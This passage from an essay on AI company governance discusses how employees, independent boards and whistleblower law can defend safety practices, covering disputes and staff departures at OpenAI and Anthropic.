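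Ben & Jerry's had a similar experience without a staff revolt. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that continued the sales. The independent board sued but failed to get a court order blocking the deal, which shows that a board set up to protect a mission can lose to an owner that controls the assets.

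### Pressure from employees

Like a chief executive, employees can defend a safety practice, and they know things that outsiders don't. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the requirement after an outcry from inside and outside the company.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic had added to public alarm in September, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day of its listing. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

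Anthropic has since responded to some of these concerns. Amodei said in November that the company had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The departures may have contributed to this, as may political pressure or the company's own view of the danger. Moving staff takes more resources than making a new promise, but managers can move them back.

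The limits of employees' protection became clearer on 9 October, when OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the researchers had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack.

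OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust", according to Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had disclosed.

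Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the hack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and the researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

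The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company must be able to stop employees from sharing secrets, and someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make AI safer. But because OpenAI hasn't said what the researchers did, their colleagues will find the rule hard to follow. The three feared that messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who can't tell which conversations are safe have a reason to avoid all of them.

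This matters most for cooperation with outsiders, because embedded evaluators and agreements between rivals both depend on employees who are willing to speak frankly to people outside the company. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover reports to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR. A researcher who tells an evaluator about a problem may therefore have less protection than one who reports it to the state.

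Resigning is a poor substitute for speaking up, because it removes the people most likely to object next time. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers would oppose weakening a safeguard and 10 of them resign in protest, only 10 of the remaining 90 would still oppose it. The protest may persuade the public or the government to act, but managers will face less resistance inside the company, especially if the replacements took the job knowing why the others left.
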